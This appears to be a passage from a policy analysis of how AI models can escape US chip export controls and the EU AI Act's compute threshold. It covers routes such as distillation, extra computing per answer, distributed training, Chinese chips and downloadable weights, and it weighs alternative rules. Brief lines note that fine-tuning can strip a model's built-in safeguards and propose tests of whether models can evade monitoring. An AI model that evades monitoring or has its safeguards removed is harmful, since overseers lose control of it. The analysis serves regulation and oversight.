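| Location reports through companies | Direct monitoring by a foreign government | Nvidia's software is in use; a European-run version is only an idea |
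| Shared licence keys | One party's power to stop chips | Methods for splitting keys are mature, but untried in AI chip licences |
| Security processors from rival suppliers | A backdoor in one supplier's processor | Concept only |

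## What escapes both chip controls and the AI Act?

Even if every AI chip reported its location accurately and every developer declared its training compute correctly, a company could still obtain a powerful model without breaking a US chip rule or crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It could use better algorithms, learn from someone else's model, run more computation for each answer, spread its training over many sites, buy Chinese chips or download a finished model. Some of these routes get around only one of the two sets of rules.

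### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, for example through better data or training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then described each model's score as:

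score = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes trained by the same recipe, give an estimate of about 0.168 for *k*. *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

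At that rate, the compute required falls tenfold in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years). An ability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach in August 2025, when the AI Act's classification rules took effect, would take about 9 × 10^23 in December 2026. By early 2028 it would take about 10^23, the Commission's working minimum for a general-purpose model.

These dates are rough because estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. A tenfold fall takes seven months at the fastest rate, while at the slowest the threshold never goes out of date. Most of the uncertainty is in *k*, which Ho and colleagues could estimate for only three Llama families.

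Anthropic has since published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training stages, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes the later training stages, as backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

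Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models could still be well above the EU threshold of 10^25, so this doesn't show that any of them escapes the AI Act. But it weakens the case that Erben and colleagues made in 2025 for raising the threshold to 10^26, because those models would then not be presumed to pose systemic risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point about US rules, saying that a limit of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

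Algorithms may also be improving faster than before, because AI now helps to develop them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI's help explained much of the change. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

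Better algorithms also weaken the US limits. If algorithms became six times as efficient over a year, the 758 H100s that exceed the remote access threshold could train a model in about 64 days that would previously have taken them 386.

Supporters of export controls can reply that a company with more chips gets more out of better algorithms. It can run more experiments, so it will probably find more of the improvements. A modest final training run can also depend on a very large stock of chips. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI was short of chips at the time because it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

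### Models built from other models

In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher", so its developer gets some of the benefit of the teacher's training without paying for it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes distillation as one of four techniques that could keep a capable model below a legal threshold. Another is expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues its training instead of starting again.

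| Technique | Possible saving in training compute | Gap in the AI Act | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Depends on the model and task | Probably none, because Recital 111 counts fine-tuning | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original compute (proposed for the US) |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about tenfold | Unclear if the teacher is below the threshold | Adjust the student's total for the saving |
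| Expansion | 20–76% | Misses cases where both versions are below the threshold | Adjust the total for the saving |
| More computing per answer | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per answer | Not counted | Take it into account |

The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Test losses in the underlying experiments varied by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos calculated how much extra compute would cut the loss by 2%, enough to be confident that the improvement was real. The law gives 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, or 14.4% more compute. They concede that some kinds of fine-tuning can greatly improve a model with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, so a 15% rule would miss those.

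Adjusting for distillation would be harder. Suppose a developer trains a student with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and spends another 5 × 10^23 running the teacher. Under the counting method that Erben and colleagues proposed, the total is 2.5 × 10^24, well below the threshold. If officials assumed that distillation had cut the compute needed tenfold, they would multiply that total by ten and get 2.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold. The actual saving varies. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Most published examples are small models, and the savings may be different for large ones.

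Distillation also matters for export controls, because the student's developer can get the answers it needs from the teacher through an ordinary account. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the Institute for Progress's estimate of the effect. The leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by past trends, that should put the US companies about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that unauthorised distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months, which would leave a gap consistent with Epoch's finding that Chinese models trail by about seven months.

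The copying is on a large scale. In February, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had harvested answers from Claude in about 16 million exchanges. A later campaign that ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect harvesting of their outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests attackers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Hiding the reasoning is less effective at protecting software work, because customers still see the code and can test whether it runs.

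Supporters of export controls can cite the same estimate, because the US advantage in chips still seems to be worth about half a year even after all this copying. A student model also can't learn from a teacher model until someone has trained the teacher.

### More computing after training

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. If it solves a programming task in 2% of attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution, 150 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing one (1 − 0.98^150). None of that computing counts towards the AI Act's threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might take only 10^24 in a system that compensates by using more computing when it answers.

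Whether chips remain a limit depends on how many answers someone wants. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time needs about 10^11 FLOP for each token, or 10^14 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it uses 1,000 times as much computing per answer, each answer takes 10^17 FLOP, and one H100 at 40% of its rated speed can produce about 340 a day, enough for a hacker who needs 300. A service that gives a million such answers a day would need about 2,900 H100s, far above the US remote access threshold, which counts chips whether they train models or run them.

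*Beyond Training* also rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or limit how people use finished models. For 15 of them, a major company already uses the underlying technology commercially, although that technology might not satisfy a regulator. The ratings involve judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and agreed on five.

Ansari groups potential cheaters by role. A company running a model could lie about which model it was, and attestation could help expose that. Attestation would not help catch a user who spread suspicious requests over many fake accounts. Cloud companies could check their customers, as they might for large training runs, but they would face huge numbers of small, automated requests. Examining individual requests would also intrude much further on privacy. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a technically advanced state that runs the model itself.

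### Training spread over many sites

Training methods that rarely need to exchange data let a developer train a model on chips in many places. INTELLECT-1, the 2024 model whose computers synchronised every 38 minutes, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/170 of the EU threshold. Later runs have probably been larger, but in 2024 this kind of training was far smaller in scale than that of the leading developers.

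Spreading training across several sites doesn't change a developer's legal position much. The AI Act counts all the compute that went into a model, wherever the chips were. The US remote access rule counts the combined capacity of linked data centres, and sites training one model together would seem to qualify as linked.

The training run would be hard to detect because no operator would see all of it, as with the customer that split its rentals among four cloud companies. Ansari notes that software for recognising AI training also becomes less accurate when the work is spread over several cloud companies.

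In their study of international agreements, Baker and colleagues say that to show nobody is breaking the rules, inspectors would have to rule out large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres. The methods they describe are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a scattered project of that size would still have bills and staff at every site. A smaller project would be easier to hide but would produce a weaker model unless its developer used one of the shortcuts above.

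### Chips made in China

Chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make won't contain any location check or licence that the US government requires. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on US technology to make them. But BIS has little power to enforce those rules inside China.

Huawei's output has been fairly small. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside analysts estimate that its Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or 79% of the H100's. If all 200,000 chips were 910Cs, their combined TPP would equal that of about 158,000 H100s, roughly a quarter of Epoch's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. These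 figures are more than a year old, and Huawei has a strong incentive to expand production.

Critics see Chinese progress as a sign that export controls are failing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, citing the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek has built by using its hardware efficiently. It also accepts that the controls limit how much computing Chinese companies have. The sixteenfold US advantage suggests that China's own chips have not yet made up for the ones it can't buy.

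The AI Act's duties don't depend on where a chip comes from. If a Chinese company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model on Huawei chips and sold it in Europe, it would have the same duties as an American competitor. The AI Office might find its compute figures harder to check, because the chips would have no US-mandated meters and the data centre might be in China.

### Models anyone can download

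Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Stored as 8-bit numbers, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 405 gigabytes, so they fit on one server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Those eight chips have about 1% of the total processing performance (TPP) at which the US remote access rule applies. If the chips are already lawfully in place, a location check or a licence will not stop them from running the model.

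The AI Act has lighter rules for models released under free and open-source licences. Their providers don't have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk. A developer that plans to publish a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must therefore assess and reduce its risks, as the developer of a closed model would.

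Those duties matter most before release. The Commission might be able to make the developer take down the official download, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model but can leave intact the filters a company runs outside it. People who run the model on their own machines don't have to use those filters.

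The Act still covers businesses that use a published model. The company with the CV tool, for example, started from an open model and still has all the duties of a high-risk provider. But few people who modify a published model do enough to take on a general-purpose provider's duties. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

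Compute rules can still help here, because somebody has to train a large model before anyone can publish it. A compute threshold gives officials a chance to ask for tests while the weights are still private.

### What could replace a single threshold?

One alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Another is to regulate the companies that build them. A third is to keep the compute threshold but use it only to choose which models to examine.

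| Route | Capability threshold | Rules for companies | Compute as a first filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Closes the gap, if someone tests the model | Closes it for the companies covered | Works only if officials keep lowering the filter |
| Distillation and reuse | Closes the gap, if someone tests the model | Misses students that outsiders train | Misses many students |
| More computing per answer | Closes the gap, if tests allow enough attempts | Can cover how a company runs its own models | Misses it |
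| Training over many sites | Closes the gap, if someone tests the model | Helps if the company is known | Depends on an honest total |
| Chinese-made chips | Covers models sold in the EU or US | Covers companies that do business there | Depends on an honest total |
| Published weights | Helps before release | Covers the original developer | Helps before release |

#### Testing what models can do

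OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Such limits would account for better algorithms, which lower the loss. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what happens later in training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks.

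Anthropic would instead test both the finished model's abilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and would measure AI's share of the work on new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes.

The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. The scale that Ho and colleagues built could help the AI Office decide which models to examine, because it needs only benchmark scores. But a single score can hide a specialised skill. Some Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted and worse at tasks involving images, and a model with unusual knowledge of dangerous viruses might likewise have an ordinary overall score. The testers would also have to choose a realistic amount of computing per answer, because a model that gets one attempt at each task will look much weaker than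 the same model with 150.

#### Regulating companies

A rule for companies would not depend on counting the compute behind each model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a US law of this kind. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. METR's study of Anthropic gives some idea of how this might work, but it also shows that the company could keep most of the best evidence from the public.

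In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider a limit on the compute a company uses to make its AI more capable. The simplest version would count everything the company does. They prefer to leave out some safety research and work on products, but would count doubtful cases because companies would have a reason to relabel their work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute.

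The simplest company rule, a limit on total computing operations, would suit chip meters better than the AI Act does, because it would require only the sum and some assurance that no chips were missing. Each exemption would again require matching some operations to their purpose. Company rules would also do little about a small firm that distils a leading model or a user who downloads one.

#### Compute as a first filter

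Even supporters of compute thresholds don't claim that compute measures danger precisely. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capabilities has weakened, but they think no other available measure works as well before a model is released. Ansari also considers thresholds useful for initial screening, but not enough alone.

The AI Act partly works this way already, because a provider can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. But the heavy duties begin with the presumption, so officials have a reason to keep the compute threshold high to avoid burdening harmless models. If crossing the threshold led only to a notification and a short set of tests, a false alarm would be much less of a burden. The Commission could then set the threshold at or below 10^25 FLOP and lower it as algorithms improved.

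Some distilled and fine-tuned models would still fall below a low filter, so the AI Office would need other reasons to open a case, such as a surprisingly high benchmark score or a complaint from a company that uses the model. With a low filter, the Office would also have to test more models every year and would need the staff to do it.
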